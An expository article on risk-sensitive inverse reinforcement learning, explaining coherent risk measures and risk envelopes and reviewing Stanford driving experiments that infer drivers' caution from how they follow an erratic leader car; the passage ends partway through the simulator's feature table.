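# Driving simulator and robot experiments testing risk-sensitive inverse reinforcement learning

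## Inverse reinforcement learning and attitudes to risk

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring what a person wants from what they do. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward, or equivalently a cost, and searches for behaviour that scores well on it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the inverse problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Engineers use the inferred reward function to predict what people around a robot will do next, and to teach machines tasks that are easier to demonstrate than to specify.

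Most of these methods assume that people care only about the average outcome. Risk-sensitive inverse reinforcement learning drops this assumption and tries to learn both what a person wants and how cautious they are. From 2017, a group based largely at Stanford University tested one version of this idea on drivers. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*, by Majumdar, Singh and colleagues, describes the first experiment. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, by Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017; later published in a journal in 2018), describes a second, run on better equipment. In each experiment, ten participants each drove a simulated car (the follower) and had to stay as close as possible to an erratic computer-driven car (the leader) without hitting it. At fixed intervals, the computer drew the leader's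 next manoeuvre at random. The experimenters set the probabilities of those draws (the true probabilities, from here on) and did not tell the participants what they were.

### From driving to a cost

Driving is an old example in this field, and a good one because almost no driver can say what they are optimising. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) lists some of what a highway driver weighs: keeping a safe following distance, driving at a reasonable speed, staying away from the kerb, perhaps slightly preferring the middle lane, and not changing lanes too often. Drivers trade these off without effort, but Abbeel and Ng, who considered themselves competent drivers, did not believe they could put numbers on the trade-offs with any confidence.

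Their way round the problem was to fix the list and leave the numbers open. Each item on the list becomes a feature, a quantity that anyone can compute from the positions and speeds of the cars. The cost of a moment of driving is then a weighted sum,

$$C = w_1\phi_1 + w_2\phi_2 + \dots + w_k\phi_k,$$

where the $\phi$s are the features and the $w$s are the feature weights, which say how much each one matters to this driver. (Abbeel and Ng wrote in terms of reward. A cost is a reward with the sign flipped.) In the car-following task the features are things like distance to the leader, relative speed and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. A participant who hangs on the leader's bumper and stamps on the brake whenever it slows seems to put a lot of weight on distance and little on jerk.

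To find the weights, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts with an arbitrary driving style and looks for weights under which the human's driving outscores it by the widest margin. It then computes the best driving style for those weights, adds it to a list of computed styles, and looks for new weights under which the human outscores every style on the list. The loop stops when no weights give the human more than a tiny margin. Some mixture of the computed styles then does about as well as the human by the human's own standards, whatever those are.

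Abbeel and Ng were explicit that, even with that guarantee, the algorithm need not recover the true weights, since different weights can produce the same driving. A learned cost function still has a large advantage over a recording of the driver's path. Traffic is different every time, so copying the exact path is useless on the next trip, whereas the cost function can be used to choose a path in a situation nobody has seen before.

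### Why a cautious driver breaks the model

Abbeel and Ng defined the quality of a driving style as the average, or *expected*, sum of its rewards over time, with later rewards discounted. Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, only the average value of each feature matters, so two driving styles with the same averages count as equally good.

Suppose one driving style has a cost of 5 on every trip, while another has a cost of 0 on nineteen trips out of twenty and 100 on the twentieth. Both average 5, so a risk-neutral driver, who minimises expected cost, has no preference between them. Most people would prefer the first if the 100 represents a collision. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, asked whether a passenger would be happy to hear that an autonomous car does not crash on average. They were equally critical of planning for the worst case, because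 a car whose only goal is never to crash would not leave the garage. Real drivers fall somewhere between these two policies, and presumably differ in how much risk they accept.

In *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, Lazzati and Metelli (2024) observed that most inverse reinforcement learning models still treat the person as risk neutral, and they listed driving among the activities in which people are not risk neutral. In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025) described matching expected returns as the conventional approach and cited the simulator study by Singh and colleagues as one of a handful of exceptions.

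An obvious fix is to keep minimising the average cost but assign collisions a higher cost. Expected utility theory, from economics, generalises this idea: a person minimises the average of a curved function of cost, so that large losses count disproportionately. Singh and colleagues raised two objections to the theory. First, the economist Matthew Rabin showed that, within it, even slight caution over moderate stakes implies absurd caution over large ones. Second, it does not distinguish between chances a person knows and chances a person can only guess at. Majumdar and Pavone also worried that, in practice, reshaping a cost function by hand until the behaviour looks right can easily lead to irrational behaviour in other situations.

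### Coherent risk measures

The Stanford group instead kept the cost the same and changed how the driver evaluates it. A risk measure $\rho$ is a rule that turns an uncertain cost $Z$ into a single number, such as its average or its highest possible value. Majumdar and Pavone suggested thinking of $\rho(Z)$ as the deposit that a licensing agency would demand from a robot's owner, before the robot is used, to cover any damage it may cause.

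In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed four conditions that a sensible rule for measuring financial risk should meet. A rule that meets all four is called a coherent risk measure.

- **Monotonicity:** if one option costs no more than another whatever happens, its risk is no higher.
- **Translation invariance:** adding a fixed, certain cost raises the risk by exactly that cost.
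- **Positive homogeneity:** doubling every possible cost doubles the risk, and likewise for any other multiple.
- **Subadditivity:** the risk of two costs taken together is no more than the sum of their separate risks.

Engineers often score an option by its average cost plus its variance, a measure of spread, but this rule breaks the first condition. Majumdar and Pavone gave a case with four equally likely outcomes, in which one controller costs 1, 2, 3 or 4 and another costs 2, 2, 3 or 4. The first controller never costs more than the second and sometimes costs less. But its costs are more spread out, so it scores 3.75 against roughly 3.44, and a robot that picks the lowest score chooses the second controller.

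The other conditions are easier to doubt as descriptions of people. Lazzati and Metelli imagined a choice between €50 for certain and a gamble that pays either €150 or nothing. They expected most people to take the gamble if they already had at least €1,000 in their wallet, but the certain €50 if their wallet was empty. These choices would violate translation invariance, because the €1,000 shifts both options by the same amount and so cannot change which is better. Subadditivity expresses the benefit of diversification, but Majumdar and Pavone conceded that its meaning is less clear when the two costs belong to a single movement, such as a humanoid robot's posture and the direction of its gaze. The same seems true of a following driver's distance and jerk, since nobody can incur one cost without the other. The four conditions began as standards for how people ought to assess risk, and the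 driving experiments go further by assuming that participants obey them.

### The risk envelope

What makes coherent risk measures useful for inference is a theorem that Singh and colleagues took from Artzner and colleagues. When the number of possible outcomes is finite, every coherent risk measure has the form

$$\rho(Z) = \max_{q \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_q[Z],$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is a closed, convex set of probability distributions over the outcomes. Convex means that any blend of two distributions in the set is in the set too. In words: take a set of candidate probabilities, compute the expected cost under each, and keep the highest. The set is the risk envelope. The theorem also runs in the other direction, so any such set defines a coherent risk measure, and learning how a person weighs risk reduces to learning the shape of a set.

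With three possible manoeuvres, all the ways of dividing probability among them form a triangle, called the probability simplex. Each corner stands for certainty about one manoeuvre, and the true probabilities are a point inside. An envelope is a patch of this triangle. If the patch shrinks to the point of the true probabilities, there is only one expected cost to compute and the driver is risk neutral. If it fills the triangle, the highest expected cost is always at the corner for the highest-cost manoeuvre, so the driver plans for the worst case however unlikely it is. Patches between these extremes are also possible, including lopsided ones that stretch towards braking and hardly at all towards acceleration. Singh and colleagues used only patches with straight edges, for which the highest expected cost always occurs at a corner of the patch, so a computer need only check the corners.

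In the coherent-risk model, the driver chooses the action with the lowest worst-case expected cost, where the worst case is taken over a set of probability distributions called the risk envelope. The experiments compare this model with a risk-neutral one, in which the driver minimises expected cost under the true probabilities.

The best-known coherent risk measure other than the plain average is conditional value-at-risk. Pick a level $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and average the cost over the worst $\alpha$ share of cases. At $\alpha = 1$ this is the ordinary expected cost, and as $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero it approaches the worst case. For a cost that varies continuously, Singh and colleagues wrote it as

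$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \mathbb{E}\left[Z \mid Z \geq v_{1-\alpha}(Z)\right],$$

where $v_{1-\alpha}(Z)$, the value-at-risk, is the threshold at which the worst $\alpha$ share begins. Value-at-risk on its own fails subadditivity, and it takes no account of how bad things get beyond the threshold. Majumdar and Pavone built an example in which it favours an option with a one-in-five chance of costing ten billion over an option that never costs more than 3. Conditional value-at-risk gets this right, because the ten billion goes into the average. It has an envelope like any other coherent measure: all the distributions in which no outcome has more than $1/\alpha$ times its true probability.

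### Known and unknown chances

A person might use a set of probabilities, rather than a single estimate, because they are cautious about chances they know or because they do not know the chances. Decision theorists call the first situation risk and the second ambiguity. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) contains the standard example. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. People mostly choose the first urn whether they are offered $10 for drawing red or $10 for drawing black, although no single estimate of the second urn's mixture makes both colours rarer there than in the first.

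An envelope can account for this. If the share of red in the second urn can be anything from 30 to 70 per cent, the lowest expected prize there is $3 whichever colour pays, compared with $5 from the first urn, so the first urn is the better choice both times. Singh and colleagues noted that this approach resembles a model of ambiguity by the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, which had done better than several competitors in experiments on one-off decisions.

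In the driving experiments, ambiguity explains participants' behaviour at least as naturally as risk does. Singh and colleagues assumed that participants know how the cars move and which manoeuvres the leader can make, but not how likely each manoeuvre is. A wide envelope might therefore mean that a participant dislikes risk, or that they have no clear idea what the leader will do next. The coherent-risk model represents both cases with the same mathematics, which is convenient for prediction but makes the envelope harder to interpret.

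### Close or far

To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose the leader keeps its speed with probability 0.7, accelerates with probability 0.2 and brakes with probability 0.1. The follower can stay close behind or hang back. Staying close carries a small penalty unless the leader brakes. Hanging back always carries a penalty, which is largest when the leader accelerates.

| Leader's manoeuvre | True probability | Other end of envelope | Cost if close | Cost if far |
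|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps speed | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Accelerates | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
| Brakes | 0.1 | 0.3 | 20 | 3 |

Under the true probabilities, the expected cost is 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9 for following close and 4.1 for following far, so a risk-neutral driver follows close.

The driver now has an envelope that runs in a straight line from the true probabilities to (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), where braking is three times as likely. At that end, the average cost is 6.7 for following close and 3.9 for following far. The driver judges each option by the point in the envelope where its average cost is highest. For following close, that point is (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), with a cost of 6.7. For following far, it is the true probabilities, with a cost of 4.1, because a driver who has hung back has the lowest cost when the leader brakes. Since 4.1 is less than 6.7, this driver drops back.

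Dropping back is already the better choice once the envelope reaches a braking probability of about 0.16, well before the end of the line. A driver who minimises conditional value-at-risk at level 0.5 would also drop back, because over the worst half of cases the average cost is 4.8 for following close and 4.4 for following far.

An observer who assumes that the driver is risk neutral can also explain why the driver drops back, by supposing that being close when the leader brakes has a cost of more than 32 for this driver, rather than the 20 in the table. Lazzati and Metelli made the general complaint that standard methods represent a person's attitude to risk only indirectly, through the reward. Nobody could tell from this one choice whether the driver is cautious or is risk neutral with a higher cost, but the two explanations predict different choices in other situations. If the leader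 is certain to brake and the follower can swerve at a cost of 25, the envelope makes no difference because no chance is left in the problem. The cautious driver then accepts the cost of 20 and does not swerve, while the risk-neutral driver with the inflated cost swerves.

The risk-neutral model is the special case of the coherent-risk model in which the envelope is a single point. At its best fit, the coherent-risk model therefore always matches the driving used for fitting at least as closely as the risk-neutral model does. A fair comparison needs later driving by the same participant that the researchers kept out of the fitting, to test whether the fitted envelope predicts it better than assuming that the person is risk neutral.

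## The 2017 joystick experiment

Majumdar and colleagues presented the first driving experiment at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in July 2017. Ten participants drove the follower with a joystick, and the leader could change its behaviour every two seconds. The researchers fitted the coherent-risk model to one minute of each participant's driving, then checked whether it predicted another minute of the same person's driving better than the risk-neutral model did.

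### The game

The set-up was more like an arcade game than a real car. Singh and colleagues, a group that includes three of the same four researchers, later called it a MATLAB game, after the programming environment that ran it. Both cars travelled at 20 metres per second by default. The joystick set the follower's speed directly, between 10 and 30 metres per second, and could also move the car sideways at up to 5 metres per second. The follower had no inertia, so a participant could slow from 30 metres per second to 10 in a tenth of a second, which made falling back from the leader much easier than on a road. This simplification also meant that the cars' positions followed simple linear equations, which kept the later calculations manageable.

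Every two seconds the computer drew one of five manoeuvres for the leader, which then held it until the next draw.

| Leader's manoeuvre | Change from usual speed | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its usual speed | none | 0.65 |
| Speeds up | 5 m/s faster | 0.025 |
| Slows down | 7.5 m/s slower | 0.025 |
| Drifts to one side | 2.5 m/s sideways | 0.2 |
| Drifts to the other side | 2.5 m/s sideways | 0.1 |

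The main danger for the participant is the leader slowing down. If the participant then continues at the usual speed, the gap shrinks by 15 metres before the next draw, and even a half-second delay in responding shrinks it by 3.75 metres. The leader slows down on only one draw in forty. At 30 draws a minute, that averages 0.75 slow-downs a minute, and nearly half of all minutes have none.

The experimenters described the leader as an "erratic driver" and asked participants to follow it as closely as possible in the direction of travel, with sideways alignment less important. A bar on the screen showed a score based on the distance to the leader. The experimenters told participants that this score would add up over time but that passing the leader would bring "significant penalties". A second bar counted down to the next draw. Participants knew the five manoeuvres and the timing of each draw,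 so the probabilities were the only part of the leader's behaviour they had to guess.

Each session lasted five minutes. For the first two, the leader drove at its usual speed while participants got used to the joystick. The next minute was practice with random manoeuvres. The last two minutes were the test, and participants knew this. The researchers used one minute of the test data for fitting and held out the other, with 30 draws in each.

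A typical participant had therefore seen the leader slow down at most once before the recorded driving began. The held-out minutes also contained few slow-downs, so the comparison between the models mostly concerns how people position themselves for a slow-down that usually does not happen.

### Preparing and reacting

The driver must position the car sensibly before each draw and then respond to the leader's actions. The prepare-react model treats these as two phases of one plan. Majumdar and colleagues started the prepare phase 0.3 seconds before each draw and ended the react phase 1.7 seconds after it, when the next prepare phase begins. They chose 0.3 seconds because it roughly matched participants' behavior, and used the same value for everyone.

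During the prepare phase the driver does not yet know the next manoeuvre, so there is only one set of joystick movements to choose. For the react phase the driver needs five, one for each manoeuvre. The model assumes that the driver chooses all of them together to solve

$$\min_{\text{plans}} \; C_{\text{prepare}} + \max_{q \in \mathcal{P}} \sum_{j=1}^{5} q_j \, C^{(j)}_{\text{react}}.$$

Here $C_{\text{prepare}}$ is the cost of the 0.3 seconds before the draw, which involves no uncertainty because the leader continues its current manoeuvre. $C^{(j)}_{\text{react}}$ is the cost of responding to manoeuvre $j$ from wherever the preparation has left the car, and $\mathcal{P}$ is the participant's risk envelope. The risk-neutral model uses the true probabilities instead of searching the envelope for the worst $q$, and is otherwise the same.

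Falling back just before a draw raises $C_{\text{prepare}}$ a little but greatly lowers the cost of responding to a slow-down. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much probability the worst distribution in the envelope gives to slow-downs, so the preparation provides information about the envelope.

The driver in this model looks only one draw ahead. Majumdar and colleagues defended this by citing a study of walking as evidence that people plan over short horizons when they are uncertain. *Towards Assessing the Human Trajectory Planning Horizon* (Carton, Nitsch and colleagues, 2016) tracked people's gaze and movements in a virtual environment where other objects disturbed their path. The results supported the hypothesis that people shorten their planning horizon to avoid unexpected collisions. That makes a short horizon plausible for someone following an erratic car, but it does not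 show that the right horizon is a single draw. The choice is also practical, because planning over several draws would multiply the number of plans to compute.

### Learning the weights from the reactions

Four features made up the driving cost. One was the squared sideways distance between the cars. Another was the squared change in the forward joystick input from one tenth of a second to the next, which penalises jerky control. The remaining two depend on $y$, the distance in metres from the follower to the leader, which is positive while the follower is behind:

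$$\log(1 + e^{10y}) - \log 2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \log(1 + e^{-10y}) - \log 2.$$

Each of these is a smoothed ramp. The left-hand one is nearly flat when the follower is ahead and rises by about 10 for every metre it trails behind. The right-hand one is nearly flat when the follower is behind and rises with every metre it moves ahead of the leader. Each ramp has its own weight, so the weights can represent a participant who minds being one metre too far forward much more than one metre too far back.

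However, the features do not jump at the leader's position, so passing the leader by ten centimetres adds very little cost, whatever the weights. If a participant imagined a fixed fine for any pass, which would be a natural reading of the instructions, the model cannot represent it.

The researchers used only the react phases to find the weights. Once the leader has started a manoeuvre, the driver's plan contains no further uncertainty, so attitude to risk has no effect on the reaction in the model. An ordinary inverse reinforcement learning method is therefore enough, and they used the one Englert and Toussaint developed in *Inverse KKT* to teach robots tasks such as sliding a box and opening a door.

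The method relies on a fact about optimal solutions. At the bottom of a valley the ground is level, and in the same way, if a movement really minimises a cost, tiny changes to it leave the cost unchanged. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions (the KKT of the title) extend this idea to problems with limits, such as a joystick that can only move so far. Englert and Toussaint assumed that the recorded movements are optimal and looked for the weights that bring the slope of the cost, at those movements, as close to zero as possible. This means solving

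$$\min_{w} \; w^{\top} \Lambda w \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \geq 0, \quad \sum_i w_i \geq 1,$$

where $w$ is the list of weights and the matrix $\Lambda$ comes from the recorded movements. The condition on the sum excludes the useless answer in which every weight is zero and every movement is therefore optimal. Computers solve problems of this form quickly and reliably.

How well the weights can be estimated depends on what happened during the minute used for fitting. The ramp for passing the leader is almost flat while the follower is behind, so a participant who never gets ahead of the leader reveals almost nothing about how much they would mind doing so. This must have been common, since the average minute had fewer than one slow-down. Yet the weight on this ramp determines how dangerous a slow-down is in the model.

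Both models in this experiment share the same weights, which the researchers fixed before they looked at the preparation. Any difference in prediction therefore comes from the envelope alone. But fixing the weights also means that the risk-neutral model can't raise the penalty for being close when the leader brakes, which is how it could account for a driver who drops back in the example of following close or far. Roughly speaking, a risk-neutral driver who faces a one-in-forty chance of a slow-down falls back an extra metre only if that metre reduces the penalty when the leader slows by more than 39 times the amount it adds when the leader does not. Unless the reactions produce weights that lopsided, the risk-neutral model will keep the car close.

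Majumdar and colleagues also worked out how to infer the weights and the envelope together. The optimality conditions then contain products of two unknowns, a probability times a weight, so the researchers treated each product as a single unknown, which makes the conditions linear again. They did not use this method for the driving game. Learning the weights first has the advantage of producing an envelope that one can plot and inspect by itself.

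### Cutting the simplex

To estimate the envelope, the researchers started with the whole probability simplex. They then used each draw in the fitting minute to remove distributions that were inconsistent with how the participant had prepared.

A small example with invented numbers shows how a cut works. Suppose that the leader can only keep its speed or brake, and that the driver chooses a gap $u$. The gap costs $(u-5)^2$ if the leader keeps its speed and $(u-15)^2$ if it brakes. A driver who was sure the leader would keep its speed would choose a gap of 5, and one who was sure it would brake would choose 15. If braking has probability $q$, the expected cost is

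$$(1-q)(u-5)^2 + q(u-15)^2.$$

An observer who knows these costs but not the driver's envelope sees the driver choose $u = 12$. If this choice is optimal, the expected cost must have zero slope at $u = 12$ under the probability the driver is guarding against. The slope there is $14 - 20q$, so $q = 0.7$. At that probability, the expected cost of the chosen gap is 0.3 × 49 + 0.7 × 9 = 21.

A driver who follows the coherent-risk model plans for the distribution in the envelope with the highest expected cost, so no distribution in the envelope can have an expected cost above 21. With the gap at 12, the expected cost is $49 - 40q$, which is at most 21 only if $q$ is at least 0.7. The observer can therefore rule out every braking probability below 0.7.

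The choice of 12 does not limit how high the envelope extends. At that gap, braking has the lower cost, 9 compared with 49, so distributions with more braking have lower expected costs and do not affect the driver's choice. Someone whose envelope runs from 0.7 to 0.75 chooses the same gap as someone whose envelope runs from 0.7 to 1.

To find the upper limit, the observer needs to see the driver in a situation where braking is the worse outcome. Suppose that braking now carries an extra penalty of 200 at any gap, and that the driver's envelope runs from 0.7 to 0.9. The driver guards against the largest braking probability, 0.9, and chooses a gap of 14. The same calculation then rules out everything above 0.9. The two observations identify the envelope only because the situations were different. Watching the driver choose 12 repeatedly in the first situation would have given the observer no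 new information.

Some choices give no cut. At a gap of 10, both outcomes cost 25, so the expected cost is 25 for every value of $q$ and the observer cannot exclude anything. A driver whose envelope covers the whole range from 0 to 1 chooses 10, but so does a risk-neutral driver who thinks the probability of braking is 0.5, and the observer cannot tell them apart.

With five manoeuvres, more than one distribution can make the slope zero, and the observer does not know which one the driver had in mind. Majumdar and colleagues took the highest expected cost among these distributions, $\tau'$, and removed only distributions with an expected cost above it. Finding $\tau'$ is a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the unknowns appear only in linear expressions, and each one took about 0.1 seconds to solve on a laptop. Because $\tau'$ is the highest value, no cut removes part of the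 true envelope if the driver is optimal and the costs are right. What remains after the last cut is an outer approximation, which contains the true envelope but may be much larger.

In the driving game, a participant reacts only to the manoeuvre that the computer draws, but the calculation needs the cost of reacting to all five. The researchers filled in the four missing reactions by computing the best response under the weights they had already learned, so most of the costs behind each cut are calculated rather than observed. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warned that the performance of this kind of model depends heavily on how well the cost function has been recovered. If the weights are wrong, the cuts fall in the wrong places and can remove parts of the envelope that should have stayed.

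Majumdar and colleagues tested the method in a simulation with ideal conditions: a random decision problem with three outcomes, a decision-maker who always chose optimally, and a cost function known to the algorithm. After about 20 choices, the remaining set was close to the true envelope. Singh and colleagues later proved that, given infinitely many optimal choices from sufficiently varied situations, the remaining set predicts exactly the same actions as the true envelope. The proof covers single decisions with a known, strictly convex cost function (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point). The driving game had 30 draws per participant, five outcomes instead of three, estimated weights, and human decision-makers, so neither result is much evidence of how tight the driving envelopes were.

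### Two driving styles

Majumdar and colleagues described two extremes among the ten participants. Participant 1 dropped far back shortly before each draw and moved in again once the leader had started its new manoeuvre. Participant 8 stayed close behind the leader the whole time. The others fell in between.

The two envelopes differed just as much. The researchers plotted them using three of the five probabilities, for keeping speed, speeding up and slowing down. Participant 1's envelope lay almost entirely in the region where the leader is very likely to slow down, while participant 8's contained only distributions in which slowing down is very unlikely. Majumdar and colleagues called participant 1 highly risk-averse, always prepared for the worst case, and participant 8 risk-neutral, largely disregarding improbable events with bad outcomes.

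The envelopes do not fully support these labels. Participant 1's envelope was concentrated far above the true probability of a slow-down, 0.025, so the fit could reflect a mistaken belief about the leader as easily as caution. A risk-neutral driver with a good idea of the true probabilities would be expected to produce participant 8's envelope, but so would someone who had never considered that the leader might slow down.

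For participant 8, both models predicted that the follower would stay close to the leader. For participant 1, the coherent-risk model predicted the participant's retreat before the draw and return after it, while the risk-neutral model predicted no significant retreat and so placed the follower much too close to the leader.

Even the coherent-risk model placed participant 1 slightly too close to the leader on average. Majumdar and colleagues suggested that this was because the model assumes participants know exactly how much the leader slows down. Participants had rarely seen the leader slow down, and someone who imagined a sharper slow-down than the real one would fall back further. They proposed adding an imaginary manoeuvre to the model in which the leader slows down even more. This would probably reduce the error, but it would also give the model another way to fit any driver who hangs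 back, whatever the reason.

Reaction time could also contribute. In the model, the driver's new plan takes effect a tenth of a second after the draw, but people need longer than that to see what the leader is doing and move a joystick. A participant who is still retreating during that delay will end up further back than the model predicts, even if their beliefs about the leader are correct.

### Prediction errors

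To compare the models on the held-out minute, the researchers had each one predict the gap between the cars over all 30 two-second cycles. Each prediction took one to three seconds to compute, about as long as the driving it covered. For each participant, the error was

$$\Delta y = \frac{1}{30} \sum_{i=1}^{30} \sqrt{\sum_k \left(\hat{y}_{k,i} - y_{k,i}\right)^2},$$

where $y_{k,i}$ is the real gap at time step $k$ of cycle $i$, and $\hat{y}_{k,i}$ is the predicted gap. The formula adds up the squared errors within a cycle instead of averaging them, so the results look larger than the typical miss in metres. A prediction that was wrong by exactly one metre throughout would score about 4.5.

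| Participant | Coherent-risk model | Risk-neutral model | Change in error with coherent-risk model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 | 9.1 | −26% |
| 2 | 8.5 | 9.7 | −12% |
| 3 | 6.3 | 7.4 | −15% |
| 4 | 5.2 | 5.8 | −10% |
| 5 | 5.8 | 6.1 | −5% |
| 6 | 2.6 | 2.7 | −4% |
| 7 | 4.0 | 4.1 | −2% |
| 8 | 3.9 | 3.4 | +15% |
| 9 | 11.6 | 5.6 | +107% |
| 10 | 3.9 | 5.7 | −32% |

The coherent-risk model has the lower error for eight of the ten participants. For three of those eight (participants 5, 6 and 7), the advantage is equivalent to 2 to 7 centimetres of constant error, which is too small to matter for a car. The gains are substantial for the other five, especially participants 1 and 10. For participant 1, the error falls from the equivalent of about 2 metres to about 1.5 metres.

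The gains are mostly largest for participants for whom the risk-neutral model does badly. This pattern is expected if the envelope captures something real, because a risk-neutral model should already do well for drivers who are close to risk neutral. Participant 8, whom the researchers singled out as risk neutral, also fits the pattern. The coherent-risk model does slightly worse for this participant, but both models' errors are small.

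Participant 10 had the largest proportional improvement, with the error falling from 5.7 to 3.9, but this result is harder to interpret because Majumdar and colleagues described only participants 1 and 8 in detail. Predictions that improved could still be poor. Participant 2's error fell by 12 per cent but was still 8.5, nearly as high as the risk-neutral model's error for participant 1.

The researchers also measured the models' errors in the sideways direction, where they did not expect caution to matter because drifting sideways does not bring the leader nearer. The two models' errors differed by 0.3 or less for everyone except participant 9, and neither model was consistently better. This is weak evidence that the coherent-risk model's advantage in following distance came from capturing caution about slow-downs rather than from extra flexibility, which could have improved its sideways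 predictions too.

### Participant 9

The coherent-risk model's error for participant 9 was 11.6, the highest in the table and more than double the risk-neutral model's 5.6. Because of this one result, the two models' average errors across all ten participants are almost equal.

Majumdar and colleagues found that participant 9's envelope covered almost the entire simplex, so the model predicted extreme caution. The researchers suggested they might have needed more data from this participant.

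Chen and colleagues blamed redundant demonstrations, meaning driving whose cuts fall in parts of the simplex that earlier cuts have already removed. In their own simulations they found many such cuts, which sometimes slowed the method's convergence. By this explanation, more driving would have improved participant 9's fit only if it included new kinds of situations. The driver who always chooses a gap of 10 is an extreme case, since a thousand observations of that choice remove none of the simplex. The published results don't show whether participant 9 drove in a similar way.

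Participant 9 does not appear to have been unusually difficult to predict, since the risk-neutral model did better for this participant than for six of the others. The problem has more to do with where the method starts. Before the first cut, the envelope is the whole simplex, which is also the envelope of a driver who plans for the worst case. If the cuts remove little, the method predicts extreme caution even though the researchers have learned little about the driver. A method that began with the true probabilities and widened the envelope only when needed to explain the driving would make the opposite mistake and treat a poorly understood driver as risk neutral. Judging by the table, that mistake would have led to much smaller prediction errors for participant 9.

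Participant 9 also shows that cutting is different from looking for the best fit. The cutting method keeps everything it cannot exclude, rather than searching for the envelope that comes closest to the recorded driving. The best-fitting coherent-risk model matches the fitting data at least as well as the risk-neutral model does. But with imperfect drivers and estimated weights, the model produced by cutting can do worse than the risk-neutral model, even on the minute of driving that produced the cuts.

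### The countdown bar and changes of style

The clearest sign of caution in the experiment was participant 1's habit of falling back just before each draw. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledged that the countdown bar may have shaped this behaviour, and that without it cautious participants might keep a large, constant distance from the leader. Drivers on a real road do not know two seconds in advance when the car in front will brake. The score bar would have encouraged the same habit, because participants lost points whenever they were far from the leader, so cautious ones lost the fewest by waiting until the last moment to fall back. The car's ability to change speed instantly would also have encouraged it.

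The bar also mattered for the model, because the division into preparing and reacting assumes that the driver knows when the next draw is coming. Majumdar and colleagues noted that irregular intervals would be easy to handle if the driver knew the timing, but left unknown timing for future work. Without a countdown, a cautious driver has to be ready all the time, so the 0.3 seconds before a draw would show no special sign of caution.

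Another limitation is that once the researchers have removed part of the simplex, no later driving can restore it. Majumdar and colleagues gave the example of someone who drives cautiously at first and becomes risk neutral halfway through. Their method would class this person as risk-averse, regardless of the second half. In the example with two manoeuvres, choosing a gap of 12 implies a braking probability of at least 0.7, and later choosing a gap of 6 implies one of at most 0.1, so no envelope satisfies both. A single careless movement of the joystick could have the same effect as a real change of style, because the method assumes that every preparation perfectly reflects what the driver wants.

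Chen and colleagues pointed out that the original formulation assumes a fixed envelope, whereas people adjust their assessment of risk as they watch what happens. Participants in the joystick game had good reason to adjust theirs. Someone who met their first slow-down halfway through the fitting minute would probably have driven more cautiously afterwards, but the cuts from the first half of that minute would have stayed in place.

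## The 2018 driving simulator experiment: task and fitted model

For their second experiment, published in the *International Journal of Robotics Research* in 2018, Singh and colleagues replaced the joystick game with Vires VTD, a commercial driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Ten participants again followed an erratic leader. The model now assumed that drivers plan for the leader's next two manoeuvres instead of one. That change ruled out the method of cutting the simplex, so the researchers fitted the envelope by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the recorded driving most probable.

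### A more realistic car

The simulator's pedals set the follower's acceleration, whereas participants in the joystick game set its speed directly. Slowing down therefore takes time, and a participant who wants a larger gap has to start braking before they need it. The steering wheel changes the angle of the front wheels, which gradually turns the car. The simulator's dynamics are nonlinear, unlike those of the joystick game.

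Every 1.5 seconds, the computer drew one of four manoeuvres for the leader: do nothing, accelerate or decelerate, with probability 0.3 each, or change lane, with probability 0.1. The leader's decelerations, which were the main danger, therefore averaged 12 a minute, compared with 0.75 slow-downs a minute in the joystick game.

The leader's manoeuvres were now patterns of acceleration instead of fixed speeds, so their effects presumably added up. A leader that decelerates twice in a row ends up slower than one that decelerates once, so the follower has a reason to plan more than one draw ahead.

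The researchers told participants to follow the leader as closely as possible, along the road and sideways, while staying behind it and avoiding collisions. They described the four manoeuvres, said that a new one began every 1.5 seconds, and explained that the leader did not respond to the participant's driving. Singh and colleagues called the game identical to the earlier one but did not mention a countdown bar or a score, so participants may have had to judge the timing of the draws themselves.

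Each session had three phases, each lasting about a minute. In the first, participants got used to the simulator. The second provided the data for fitting the models, and the third provided the held-out data, 51 segments of 1.5 seconds each. In each of the last two phases, all ten participants faced the same sequence of manoeuvres, so differences in the gaps they kept cannot be due to some of them seeing more braking.

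The researchers again did not tell participants the true probabilities. They noted that the task could therefore count as a test of ambiguity, or as a test of risk because participants could learn the probabilities from experience. With a dozen decelerations a minute, participants could learn much faster than in the joystick game. But this time they apparently had no practice minute with random manoeuvres, so much of that learning would have happened during the minute used for fitting.

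### Six features

The cost of driving is a weighted sum of six features. In the table, $x$ is the forward distance in metres from the follower to the leader, $v$ is the difference in their forward speeds, $y$ is the sideways distance between them, and $s$ is the follower's sideways position on the road.

| What the feature penalises | Formula |
|---|---|
| Being closer than 2.5 m | $\log(1 + e^{-(x-2.5)}) - \log 2$ when $x < 2.5$ |
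| Being further away than 2.5 m | $\log(1 + e^{0.05(x-2.5)}) - \log 2$ when $x > 2.5$ |
| Travelling at a different speed from the leader | $\log(1 + e^{0.1\lvert v \rvert}) - \log 2$ |
| Jerk | squared change in acceleration from one time step to the next |
| Sideways distance from the leader | $\log(1 + e^{0.1\lvert y \rvert}) - \log 2$ |
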